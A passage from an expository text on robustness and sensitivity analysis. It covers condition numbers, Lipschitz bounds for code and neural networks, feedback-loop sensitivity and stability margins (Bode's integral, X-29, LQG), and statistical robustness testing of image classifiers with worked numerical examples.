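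Changing one right-hand side to 2.0002 produced only half of that amplification, a 100% change in the solution from a 0.005% change in the input. The full amplification appears when both right-hand sides are wrong in opposite directions, as with 1.9999 and 2.0002, which give the solution (−1.0001, 3). An engineer who varied one number at a time would underestimate the worst case by a factor of two.

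For several problems, including matrix inversion, the condition number also measures how close the problem is to having no unique answer. Higham (2020) explains in *What Is a Condition Number?* that 1 divided by the condition number is the smallest relative change to the input that would make the condition number infinite. Here, setting both coefficients of y to 1.00005 changes the matrix by about one part in 40,000 and makes the lines exactly parallel.

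UConn's *Condition number of a matrix* (2018) stresses that a condition number depends on the problem being solved as well as on the matrix. If someone needs only the total x + y, the first equation gives it directly. The total is 2 for both (1, 1) and (0, 2), and an error in the first right-hand side changes it by the same amount. The source of the error also matters. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and a condition number of 40,000 removes about five of them, so rounding does little harm here. However, measurements accurate only to the fourth decimal place cannot determine x and y.

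### How programs become discontinuous

Most programs have no single formula to differentiate, because a conditional statement can send two nearby inputs down different paths. This does not always make the output jump. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that every classic sorting algorithm contains conditional branches, but if each number in a list changes by at most 1, each entry in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. A tiny change can determine whether the program swaps two equal entries, but swapping them leaves the list the same.

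A branch breaks continuity only when its two sides give different values at the boundary. For example, a program might return x/2 if x > 2, and −5x + 11 otherwise. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so the program is continuous. If the 11 were mistyped as 12, the output would drop from 2 to 1 as x passed 2.

A loop can also amplify an input error if the error changes the number of iterations. Suppose a program subtracts 1 from x while x is at least 1. It turns 3 into 0 but 2.9999 into 0.9999. Each subtraction is continuous, but the loop runs one fewer time for the smaller input.

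Rounding can make a program take the wrong branch even when its input is exact. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so a program that checks whether the sum exceeds 0.3 gets the wrong answer. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, warn that in finite precision "almost every test is potentially unstable", meaning that the computed path may differ from the one exact arithmetic would take. The size of the resulting error again depends on how much the two branches' outputs differ at the boundary.

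### Proving a bound for code

The proof method of Chaudhuri and colleagues has two parts, the first of which establishes continuity. For each conditional statement, their tool finds the values at which the condition can flip, then uses an automatic theorem prover to check that both branches give the same result there. For a loop, it must show that one pass is continuous and that any pass a tiny change could add or remove would leave the variables unchanged. The subtraction loop fails the second check.

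Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm needs a more powerful rule. When two places are equally far from the start, a tiny change in the input can change which one the loop handles first, so a single pass through the loop is not continuous. The rule treats the tied passes as one group, because their combined result is the same in any order. The programmer sometimes has to mark the groups by hand.

The second part bounds the slope along each path through the program. The tool builds a matrix of upper bounds on slopes, much like a Jacobian, and multiplies the matrices of consecutive statements, following the chain rule. For a conditional, it keeps the matrices of both branches or merges them by taking the larger entries. For a loop, it multiplies the matrix of one pass by itself, up to the maximum number of passes.

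In the small example, the slopes have absolute values of 1/2 and 5, and the whole program has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The proof needs the slope bound to limit how fast the output can change along each path as the input moves gradually from one value to another, and it needs continuity to rule out a jump between paths.

In tests on 13 standard algorithms, the tool verified the continuity of 11 and found the best possible constant for 9 of those. Some of the results are below, where N is the number of links in the network.

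| Algorithm | True constant | Constant the tool proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 1 | 1 |
| Quicksort | 1 | None (continuity not verified) |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | N | N |
| Bellman–Ford shortest paths | N | N² |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | N | Exponential in N³ |

For a network of 100 links, the bound for Bellman–Ford is 10,000, but the actual amplification is 100. The three shortest-path algorithms compute the same distances, so their bounds differ only because their code is written differently.

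These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Gazeau and colleagues include rounding, and one of their examples is CORDIC, a method that pocket calculators use to compute cosines. It adds up smaller and smaller turns, left or right, until the total is within a tolerance e of the requested angle. A tiny change in the requested angle can reverse one turn and alter the later ones. The researchers use the stopping rule instead of following the turns. Each run must stop within e of its requested angle, so the final angles of two runs differ by at most the difference between their requested angles plus 2e. Converting this into a bound on the cosine takes more work, and the researchers did the hardest step by hand.

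*Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a program amplifies input changes by at most a given factor, even if the program is a simple deterministic machine that reads one string of letters and writes another. A practical algorithm exists for machines that write exactly one letter for each letter they read.

### Bounds for one fixed error

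When a program is discontinuous, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but an engineer may still want to know how large the jump in output can be. In *Symbolic Robustness Analysis*, Majumdar and Saha (2009) calculate how much the output can change when an input is wrong by a fixed amount. They use symbolic execution, which runs the code with symbols in place of numbers to find what each path computes and which inputs lead to it. Numerical optimisation then finds the largest difference in outputs over all the paths. Their tool also generates test inputs that demonstrate the worst case.

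This kind of bound suits the system described earlier, which has a gain of 2 near its nominal input but gives an output that is too high by 1 once the input is more than 0.005 from that value. The outputs can differ by at most 1.02 for two inputs 0.01 apart, and still by up to 1.002 for two inputs 0.001 apart. A sensor ten times as accurate would therefore barely reduce the worst error, and the money would be better spent on correcting the formula.

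Researchers have applied both approaches to the same car software, which sets two transmission pressures based on the speed and throttle angle. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the first pressure is constant, and so trivially robust, while the second is discontinuous. Their method can only reject the second pressure, whereas a fixed-error bound would show whether the jump is large enough to matter to the driver. However, a bound for an error of 0.01 does not cover an error of 0.02, while a Lipschitz constant applies to both.

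### Bounds on properties of data

Campion and colleagues, who measure distances between properties of the data, have generalised the proof rules for Lipschitz bounds to match. Their condition, abstract Lipschitz continuity, has the usual form:

distance between output properties ≤ k · distance between input properties

Suppose the program mentioned earlier, which counts the letter "a" in a file, reports only the band that contains the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input property is how often each character occurs, so shuffling a file must not change the band. Adding one "a" to a file that has nine moves the result to the next band, whose upper end is 10 higher, so k is 10. If the program reported the exact count, k would be 1. Bands hide most small changes in the count but magnify those that move it into another band.

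### Chains of components

When one component f passes its output to another component g, the second amplifies whatever error the first lets through:

|g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))| ≤ L_g · |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L_g · L_f · |x′ − x|

The constants therefore multiply. Ten stages, each with a constant of 2, can amplify an error by at most a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, enough to turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 1. If each constant is 1.1, the limit is about 2.6.

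The bounds of two chained components can be multiplied only if the second bound measures its input in the same way as the first measures its output. If the measures differ, Campion and colleagues also multiply by a factor t that converts one distance into the other, so the bound for the chain is k₁ · t · k₂. Sometimes no finite t exists, and then separate proofs that each component is robust don't establish that the combination is. For example, suppose the guarantee for the first component covers only the length of the text it produces, and the second component counts the letter "a". The texts "aaaa" and "bbbb" have the same length, but their counts are 4 and 0.

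The product of the stages' constants is always a valid bound, but it is exact only if every stage can amplify the same initial error by its maximum factor. Suppose one stage doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next stage does the reverse. Each stage has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged.

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so such a layer amplifies an error by at most the norm of its weight matrix. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a guaranteed upper bound on the whole network's amplification and takes very little computation. However, the error that one layer amplifies most is usually not the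 one that the next layer amplifies most, and ReLU blocks some errors completely, so the actual amplification can be smaller than the bound.

Multiplying the norms of a network's layers can greatly overestimate how much the network amplifies an error. Consider a small network whose first layer turns x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and whose second layer adds them to give |x|. The layers' norms are 1 and 2, so their product is 2, but the true maximum amplification is 1 because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both above zero. Ten copies in a row still compute |x|, with a true maximum of 1, but the product of their norms is 1,024. If the input error is 0.01 and the permitted output error is 0.1, the product gives a bound of 10.24, which is too loose to show that the output error stays within the limit, although it can never exceed 0.01. Methods that analyse the layers together can give much tighter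 bounds, but they need more computation.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the constant instead of an upper bound. An engineer can run a system on many pairs of nearby inputs, or calculate the Jacobian at many points, and record the largest amplification, but the true constant may be much larger. Suppose a function is almost flat except on a steep stretch that covers a thousandth of its input range. If the engineer calculates the slope at 1,000 random points, there is a 37% chance that all of them miss the steep stretch. For the ten copies of the small network, sampling would give 1 and the product gives 1,024, so together they show only that the true constant is between those values.

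Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that random tests are more likely to cover a program's behaviour if the program is robust, because its behaviour then has no isolated peaks. Sampling is therefore most reliable for the programs with the fewest problems to find. They also describe a method by Jha and Raskhodnikova that runs the program without reading its code. With a stated level of confidence, it distinguishes programs with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 from programs that are far from meeting that condition. The method applies to a narrower class of programs, and it may accept or reject a program that only just breaks the condition.

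### Finding the input that matters most

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of the output among the inputs, which helps an engineer with a limited budget decide which input to measure more accurately. Suppose the surveyor's errors in distance and angle are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.1°. Multiplying each standard deviation by its entry in the Jacobian and squaring the result gives contributions of 0.030 and 0.122 m² to the variance of the height, so the angle accounts for 80%. Halving the angle error would cut the standard deviation of the height from 0.39 m to 0.25 m, while halving the distance error would cut it only to 0.36 m.

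The Jacobian is a poor guide when the output is far from linear over the range of the errors. Analysts then run the system many times, often thousands, on randomly drawn inputs and estimate Sobol indices. The first-order index of input Xᵢ, for an output Y, is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the index for an input Xᵢ, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the output's total variance.

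First-order indices do not measure interactions. If the output is the product of two independent inputs that both average zero, fixing either one leaves an average output of zero, so both indices are 0. Varying one input at a time, with the other held at zero, would also show no effect. The total-effect index of Xᵢ includes interactions. It is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if one fixed every input except Xᵢ. In this example, it is 1 for both inputs.

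The standard indices assume that the inputs vary independently, which is wrong for pairs such as darkness and motion blur. They also describe typical variation, not the worst case. For example, an input that causes an error of 1 in one run out of 10,000 adds about 0.0001 to the variance. If the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, so that input accounts for about 1% of the total and will probably rank near the bottom.

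## Sensitivity in systems with feedback and memory

Most of the calculations so far treat a system as a function that takes an input, returns an output and stops. A cruise control or a software agent that uses tools keeps running, and each of its outputs can change the inputs it receives next. The same error can therefore pass through the system many times, and a bound on the error in one output does not limit the error that accumulates over time.

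Suppose a system multiplies its current error by a fixed factor at every step. A factor of 1.1 turns an error of 0.01 into about 138 after 100 steps, though it looks harmless in a one-step test. With a factor of 0.9, the same error shrinks to less than 0.000001. With a factor of exactly 1, a single error stays the same size, but a new error of 0.01 at each step adds up to 1 after 100 steps. The bounds for a chain of components also multiply, but unlike a loop, a chain ends after a known number of stages.

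Engineers therefore have to judge the whole controlled system over time. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2023) gives the example of a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The controller keeps the pole up when each push has its nominal force of 10 newtons, but lets it fall when the force is 20 newtons. The paper defines the controller's robustness as the largest set of such deviations for which every possible run keeps the pole's angle and the cart's position within stated limits.

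### Effects that stay bounded and fade

Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set two requirements for computers that control physical equipment. Bounded disturbances must have bounded effects, and the effect of an isolated disturbance must disappear over time. They call the combined property input-output dynamical stability. In slightly shortened notation, it requires that at every time step t

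Oₜ ≤ max over t′ ≤ t of μ(γ(Iₜ′), t − t′) + ρ.

The terms are as follows:

- Iₜ′, the input cost, is the size of the disturbance at step t′. It is zero when there is no disturbance.
- Oₜ, the output cost, measures how far the system's behaviour at step t is from the intended behaviour. It is zero when the system behaves as intended.
- γ converts the size of a disturbance into a limit on its effect. It is continuous, rises with the size of the disturbance and starts from γ(0) = 0.
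- μ lowers that limit as the disturbance recedes into the past. At age zero it changes nothing, so μ(c, 0) = c, and it falls towards zero as the age t − t′ grows.
- ρ is a fixed allowance for error that remains even without a disturbance. In the strict version of the property it is zero.

For example, suppose a drone must hold its height in wind. Let γ allow 0.4 metres of height error for each metre per second of wind, let μ halve that limit every second, and let ρ be 0.05 metres. A single gust of 5 metres per second can push the drone at most 2.05 metres off its target height, and five seconds later the error is at most 0.11 metres. If the wind keeps blowing at up to 5 metres per second, the error may persist but never exceeds 2.05 metres.

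The inequality uses the largest remaining effect of any past disturbance, not the sum of the effects, so γ has to be large enough to cover disturbances that accumulate. If a deviation halves at every step, one disturbance of size 1 moves the system by 1, but a disturbance of size 1 at every step moves it towards 2. A test with a single gust would therefore underestimate γ.

Other definitions for systems that keep running require the deviation to be proportional to the disturbance, but do not require it to fade. Dijkstra had earlier called a network of computers self-stabilising if it returns to normal behaviour within finitely many steps of a disturbance. Rungger and Tabuada treat this as a special case of their property.

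### Errors that die out and errors that do not

Friction and heat loss damp many physical disturbances, but a stored bit keeps its value until something overwrites it, so digital systems can easily break the second requirement. *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* describes a simple machine that reads a string of letters and writes one letter for each. Changing the first input letter puts the machine in a different state, where it stays, so every output letter changes, however long the string is. In another machine, the same change alters only the first output letter.

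A brief electrical fault can have very different effects in two almost identical circuits. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, each circuit outputs 1 if either its current input or a stored signal is 1. One circuit stores its output and the other stores its input, in both cases from one time unit earlier (here one second). Suppose the input should always be 0, but a fault turns it to 1 for a millisecond. The circuit that stores its output repeats the false pulse every second forever, so after an hour its output has been wrong for 3.6 seconds. The circuit that stores its input repeats the pulse only once, so its output is wrong for two milliseconds in total.

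An input with the correct value can still arrive at the wrong time. Henzinger and colleagues compare two monitors that check whether ticks arrive too far apart. If the limit is one second, a slightly slow clock might send ticks every 1.001 seconds. One monitor waits for the next tick before labeling the whole interval, so the slow clock changes its output from "on time" throughout to "late" throughout. The other reports "on time" from each tick until a second has passed and then "late" until the next tick, so its output changes for only one millisecond per interval. The first monitor's verdicts are correct, since every interval is too long, but it is a poor choice if the system that receives them reacts strongly to them.

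### How feedback reduces sensitivity

Feedback can also make a system much less sensitive than its parts. In a basic control loop, a controller C compares the measured output y with a target r and drives the plant P, the machine or process under control. Suppose for now that P and C simply multiply their inputs, and that a disturbance d adds to the output. Then

y = PC(r − y) + d,

and solving for y gives

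y = [PC / (1 + PC)] · r + [1 / (1 + PC)] · d.

The factor in front of d is the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + PC). A disturbance of 1 moves the output by 1 without the controller and by S with it. The factor in front of r is the closed-loop gain, T = PC/(1 + PC).

S also measures how much a change in the plant matters. Differentiating T with respect to P gives the formula that Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, uses for small changes:

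dT/T = S · dP/P.

In other words, S is the relative condition number of the closed-loop gain with respect to the plant.

If PC = 100, then T = 100/101, or about 0.9901. If wear reduces the plant's gain by 20%, PC falls to 80 and T falls to 80/81, or about 0.9877. This is a fall of only about 0.25%, compared with 20% in the output without feedback. The formula for small changes predicts a fall of 0.2/101, or 0.20%. Lecture slides from Lund University (2018) give an exact rule for changes of any size, which uses the value of S after the change and gives 0.2/81, or 0.25%.

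High gain does not protect against sensor errors. The controller brings the measured value close to the target, so if the sensor reads too high by n, the true output ends up too low by T · n, which here is 99% of n. If a thermostat's thermometer reads one degree high, the room stays almost one degree too cold. Since S + T = 1, a controller cannot make both S and T close to zero.

### How delay turns high gain into instability

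The calculation above assumes that the controller responds instantly. Suppose instead that each measurement takes effect one step later:

yₜ₊₁ = 100(r − yₜ).

The output could still stay at 100/101 of the target, but each step multiplies any deviation from that value by −100. A deviation of 0.01 becomes −1, then 100, then −10,000, so the gain that reduced the effect of a 20% plant change to 0.25% now makes the loop useless.

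Practical controllers avoid this by using high gain only for slow changes. Engineers therefore calculate the loop gain L = PC separately for each frequency ω. L is a complex number. Its magnitude is the factor by which one trip around the loop amplifies a sine wave, and its angle is how far the trip shifts the wave in its cycle. A delay of τ seconds adds a shift of ωτ radians. At some frequency the total shift reaches half a cycle, so the correction arrives after the error has changed sign and adds to it. If L equals −1 there, the wave sustains itself without input, and S = 1/(1 + L) is infinite.

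Suppose a feedback loop changes its output at a rate of k times the measured error. For slow changes, its gain is k/ω in magnitude, where ω is the frequency of the disturbance. If k = 10 per second, the gain is 100 for a disturbance at 0.1 radians per second, or about one cycle per minute. With a delay of τ, the loop is stable if k is below π/(2τ). A delay of 0.1 seconds puts this limit at 15.7, so the loop is stable at k = 10. If the delay grows to 0.2 seconds, perhaps because someone adds a task to the same processor, the limit falls to 7.9. The loop's oscillations then grow, even though the controller's settings and the plant's gain have not changed.

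### The distance to instability

As the frequency varies, L traces a curve in the complex plane called the Nyquist curve. The distance from a point on this curve to −1 is |1 + L|, and |S| is 1 divided by that distance. The peak of |S| over all frequencies, Mₛ, is therefore 1 divided by the curve's smallest distance from −1, which measures how close the system is to instability. If Mₛ = 2, that smallest distance is 0.5.

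The peak guarantees minimum values for two traditional safety factors. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before a stable loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra shift that it can tolerate. If the gain margin is g, the curve crosses the negative real axis at −1/g, which is a distance of 1 − 1/g from −1. That distance must be at least 1/Mₛ, so

g ≥ Mₛ / (Mₛ − 1).

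For the phase margin φ, the relevant point has magnitude 1 and lies at an angle φ from −1. Its straight-line distance from −1 is 2 sin(φ/2), so

φ ≥ 2 arcsin(1 / (2Mₛ)).

A peak of 2 therefore guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least about 29 degrees. The table compares two settings of the loop with a 0.1-second delay.

| | k = 10 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a slow disturbance that remains (0.1 radians per second) | 1% | 2% |
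| Peak of S | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Gain margin | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Phase margin | 33° | 61° |
| Delay at which the loop becomes unstable | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |

Halving k doubles the effect of slow disturbances, but it also doubles the delay that the loop can tolerate.

Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low peak. Each margin describes a change in gain alone or phase alone, while real equipment usually differs from its model in both. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) show measurements from many hard disk drives whose gain and phase both depart from the design model at high frequencies. They also construct a loop that tolerates a 2.1-fold gain increase or a 45-degree phase shift, but becomes unstable when both change slightly at once. They warn that automated design can produce such loops, because an optimiser can improve both margins while the curve moves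 closer to −1 between the points that the margins measure.

For some plants, no controller can achieve a low peak. If a plant's error grows as e^(pt) without control and the feedback has a delay of τ, Åström gives e^(pτ) as a lower limit on the peak. His example is a stick balanced upright, which falls faster the shorter it is. Keeping pτ below 0.33 keeps this limit below about 1.4. For that, a person with a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds needs a stick at least about half a metre long, while a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one of 4 centimetres.

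### Bode's constraint

Hendrik Bode, who studied feedback amplifiers, published a constraint in 1945 that limits what any redesign of the controller can achieve. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, states it as

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · (sum of the growth rates of the unstable parts of L).

The result applies to a linear loop with one input and one output, whose properties do not change with time. The closed loop must be stable, and L must fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L has no unstable parts, the integral is zero. Frequencies at which S is below 1 contribute negative area, so S must exceed 1 at other frequencies to balance it, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

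Suppose a controller holds S at 0.1 up to 10 radians per second, and the hardware prevents it from having any effect above 50. The negative area is 10 × ln 10, or about 23. To balance it over the remaining 40 radians per second, S must reach at least 1.8 somewhere. If the designer requires 0.01 instead of 0.1, S must reach at least 3.2. An unstable plant requires additional positive area, which raises this minimum peak further.

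Loops that don't meet these conditions can avoid the trade-off. If L falls off only as 1/ω, the integral can be negative, and for L = k/ω with a constant phase shift of 90 degrees, S is below 1 at every frequency. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2025) analyses a controller that uses stored past signals to cancel disturbances that almost repeat. The controller can suppress a wider band around each repeating frequency without amplifying other disturbances, although poorly chosen settings still cause amplification at some frequencies. Such designs depend on the loop's behaviour at high frequencies, where small extra lags in motors and sensors usually make L fall off faster than the model predicts.

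The best-known application of Bode's integral is to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its flight computer. Design teams argued for years over why they could not meet the military requirement of a 45-degree phase margin. Gunter Stein analyzed the problem in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. The instability grew at a rate of 6 per second, and the hardware worked up to about 40 radians per second. Stein's formula gives a peak of S of about 1.7 for these values, but a 45-degree margin is guaranteed only if the peak is 1.31 or less. Stein said this calculation would have shown at the start that the aircraft was "going to be marginal".

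Grauer, an engineer at NASA, checked this against detailed models of the aircraft and found that the estimate was too optimistic. In the two most unstable cases, the peaks were 2.0 and 2.7, and the phase margins were about 35 degrees. The method also did not predict the margins well for NASA's newer X-59, and Grauer still prefers conventional analysis for design. Bode's integral seems most useful as an early warning that a problem will be hard.

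A high peak removes the guarantee of a 45-degree phase margin but does not rule one out, so Åström's conclusion from a similar calculation that such a margin was impossible for the X-29 does not follow. One of Grauer's X-29 models, for a less unstable flight condition, has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear plant with random noise using linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which minimises a weighted average of squared errors and control effort. An LQG controller estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate. A simpler version, which measures the whole state directly, was known to tolerate a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control guarantees no minimum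 tolerance of this kind.

Doyle's counterexample is a plant with two state variables. Let q be the weight on errors and σ the strength of the noise, and let a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ). The optimal loop becomes unstable if the plant's gain exceeds its modelled value by more than a fraction 1/(ab). A gain error of 6.25% is enough when q and σ are close to zero, and 0.01% is enough when both are 10,000. The margin shrinks towards zero as q and σ grow, although engineers at the time often regarded larger values as a way to improve sensitivity.

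The controller is still optimal by its own criterion, but that criterion covers only the modelled plant, so it doesn't penalize a loop that would fail after a tiny change. The estimator also relies on the modelled gain, so an error in the gain corrupts the estimate the controller acts on. Doyle concluded only that designers must test the margins of each design, and the example doesn't show that most LQG controllers are fragile.

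The same problem affects controllers found by reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts a controller by trial and error to earn higher rewards. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) applied this method to a version of Doyle's plant. The learned controller's performance was within 8.3% of the optimum, but a 1.1% rise in the plant's gain would make the loop unstable. The optimal controller for that version could tolerate a rise of only 0.07%.

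*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of a small lag that the learning method ignores, such as the electrical lag in a motor. Methods that learned a controller directly from data were more sensitive to the lag than expected and needed much less aggressive settings to remain stable. The researchers recommend estimating a model first, so that engineers can check the stability margins before running the controller on the real machine.

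### Testing the parts and testing the loop

A typical component test feeds a controller stored inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The outputs do not affect the next inputs, so the test leaves out the feedback. In the earlier example with k = 10, the loop is stable if the delay in the finished system is 0.1 seconds but unstable if it is 0.2 seconds. The controller would give identical results in such a test in both cases.

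As with chains of components, guarantees for the parts of a loop may not hold for the whole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a controller without delay, then connects it to a Smith predictor, a component that uses a model of the plant to compensate for delay. Existing guarantees for learned controllers do not automatically apply to this arrangement, according to the paper. Most learning methods designed for delays have performed better in experiments but lack proof that the loop is stable, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026).

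Even a test of the complete loop can miss an instability if it checks only one response. Åström describes a plant whose error grows as e^t and a controller that cancels this growth exactly in the calculation. The output follows a change in the target smoothly, but a constant load of only 0.001 on the plant's input moves the output by about 11 after ten seconds. Similarly, Seiler and colleagues warn that in a system with several loops, varying one loop at a time while the others stay at their nominal values can make the system look more robust than it is.

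An engineer can still use component measurements to establish that a loop is stable by combining them with a calculation for the whole loop. Suppose the real plant differs from its model by a relative amount δ at each frequency, and this difference is itself stable. A loop that is stable with the modelled plant then remains stable with the real one if |δ| · |T| is below 1 at every frequency, by the small-gain theorem. In the loop with k = 10 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, |T| peaks at 2.3 near 13 radians per second, so the plant may differ from its model by up to 43% there. Doubling the delay changes the plant by about 120% at that frequency, far beyond the limit. At 0.1 radians per second, the change is only 1%, so a test with slowly varying inputs would probably miss it.

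## Testing with ordinary variation

A stability calculation needs a model of the plant, and a Lipschitz bound needs a formula or source code. An assessor of a camera or a large neural network often has neither, or has only a bound too loose to settle anything. The alternative is to run the system on changed inputs and count how often its output changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw nominal inputs at random from the domain of use, leaving out any that the developers used for training.
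2. For each nominal input, generate a perturbation of a kind and size that occurs in practice.
3. Run the system on both versions of the input, keeping everything else the same.
4. Count the decisions that changed and, if the correct answers are available, the errors before and after.

Generating the perturbations takes the most judgement. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) model them separately for each application and, if necessary, for each input. A temperature sensor may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones, and a percentage cannot exceed 100 even with measurement error. For categories such as diagnosis codes, they suggest a table of the probabilities that one value changes to another.

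Testers of the bracket camera could darken stored photographs in software, which takes little effort. Alternatively, they could dim the lamp and photograph each bracket again, which would also capture how the sensor responds to poor light.

### Matched pairs

Suppose the testers photograph 2,000 brackets at nominal brightness and again with the lamp 10% dimmer. The camera makes 1,920 correct decisions the first time and 1,880 the second. The performance drop is the difference in accuracy, 96% − 94% = 2 percentage points. Between the two runs, 60 decisions changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 80/2,000 = 4%.

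Another 2,000 brackets would give slightly different numbers, so both results need a confidence interval. For a flip rate f from n independent pairs, the usual approximate 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 · √(f(1 − f)/n),

which here runs from 3.1% to 4.9%. If b decisions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the interval for the performance drop is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

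or 1.1 to 2.9 points. If the testers had used a different batch of 2,000 brackets for the dim photographs, the interval would have been 0.7 to 3.3 points, because chance differences between the batches would have added to the uncertainty.

A second photograph at nominal brightness is a useful control. If vibration and sensor noise alone change 1% of decisions between two photographs taken at that brightness, the dimmer lamp did not cause the whole 4%.

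### Which measures need correct labels

To calculate a performance drop, testers need the correct answer for every input, which someone usually has to supply by hand. They can calculate a flip rate on unlabelled images from production because it only requires comparing two outputs, but they still need reason to believe that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Sometimes the flip rate is also the more relevant measure. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. The correct decision may be hard to establish, but if the applicant challenges the rejection, the insurer can show that slightly different data would have led to the same result. For numerical outputs, they count a change only if it exceeds a set tolerance.

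The ISO/IEC draft also allows testers to measure a performance drop between two separate datasets, which may differ in size and source. A hospital could use this method to compare a model's accuracy on scans from its old and new machines. It could not calculate a flip rate, which requires paired scans, because the patients are different.

### The 2019 corruption benchmarks

Researchers had long tested image classifiers on noisy or blurred pictures, but each group chose its own noise and blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard set of 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark applies them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

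Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network by its errors on corrupted images as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a newer one, averaged 76.7% across the 15 kinds of corruption, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images. When they compared only the increase in errors due to corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so most of its apparent gain in robustness came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

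A second benchmark measures flip probability and needs no labelled images. It uses short sequences in which an image changes gradually, for example by growing slightly in each frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that the model classifies differently. For random noise, the benchmark compares each noisy frame with the clean image instead. ResNet-18, a smaller network, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the image changed in scale, which averages nearly five label changes for one object over 30 steps.

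Hendrycks and Dietterich instead define "flip rate" as a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's average flip rate of 58% therefore means it changed its label 58% as often as AlexNet, not on 58% of images.

The standard severities make it easy to compare networks, but they are not physical units. An assessor who wants to use "severity 3" in a robustness claim first has to find out how it compares with the blur from the actual lens.

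### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the required behaviour holds when perturbations come from a stated distribution. For a classifier f that must keep its label at a nominal input x, it is

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = f(x)), with δ drawn from the distribution D.

The average of PR(x) over the domain measures robustness for the whole system and equals 1 minus the expected flip rate. Unlike worst-case robustness, this average can be high even if some perturbation in the set causes a failure.

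*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages accuracy under random noise over only the images that the model labels correctly without noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 97.64% when the noise changed each pixel by up to 0.03, 76.19% at 0.08, and 47.07% at 0.12.

This score leaves out images that a model labelled wrongly before noise was added, so ranking models by it alone is risky. One model trained to resist attacks scored 99.27% at a noise level of 0.03, but it labelled only 73.98% of the clean images correctly, compared with 94.85% for the ordinary model. Multiplying each model's score by its clean accuracy gives the share of all images it labelled correctly both before and after the noise, which was about 73% for the attack-trained model and 93% for the ordinary one. At a noise level of 0.12 the order reverses, with 69%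 for the attack-trained model and 45% for the ordinary one, so the better model depends on how much noise is expected.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied the *PRBench* protocol to microscope images of bowel tissue. They trained two networks to distinguish nine types of tissue and tested them on images corrupted in six ways.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
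|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Under the *PRBench* protocol, these scores cover only images that the model classified correctly before they were altered, so the right baseline is 100% rather than the 90.68% clean-image accuracy that the paper uses for ResNet-18. Motion blur therefore made ResNet-18 mislabel about 60% of the images it had classified correctly. The paper does not report how strong the blur was, so a hospital cannot tell whether its own microscope would cause a similar drop in accuracy.

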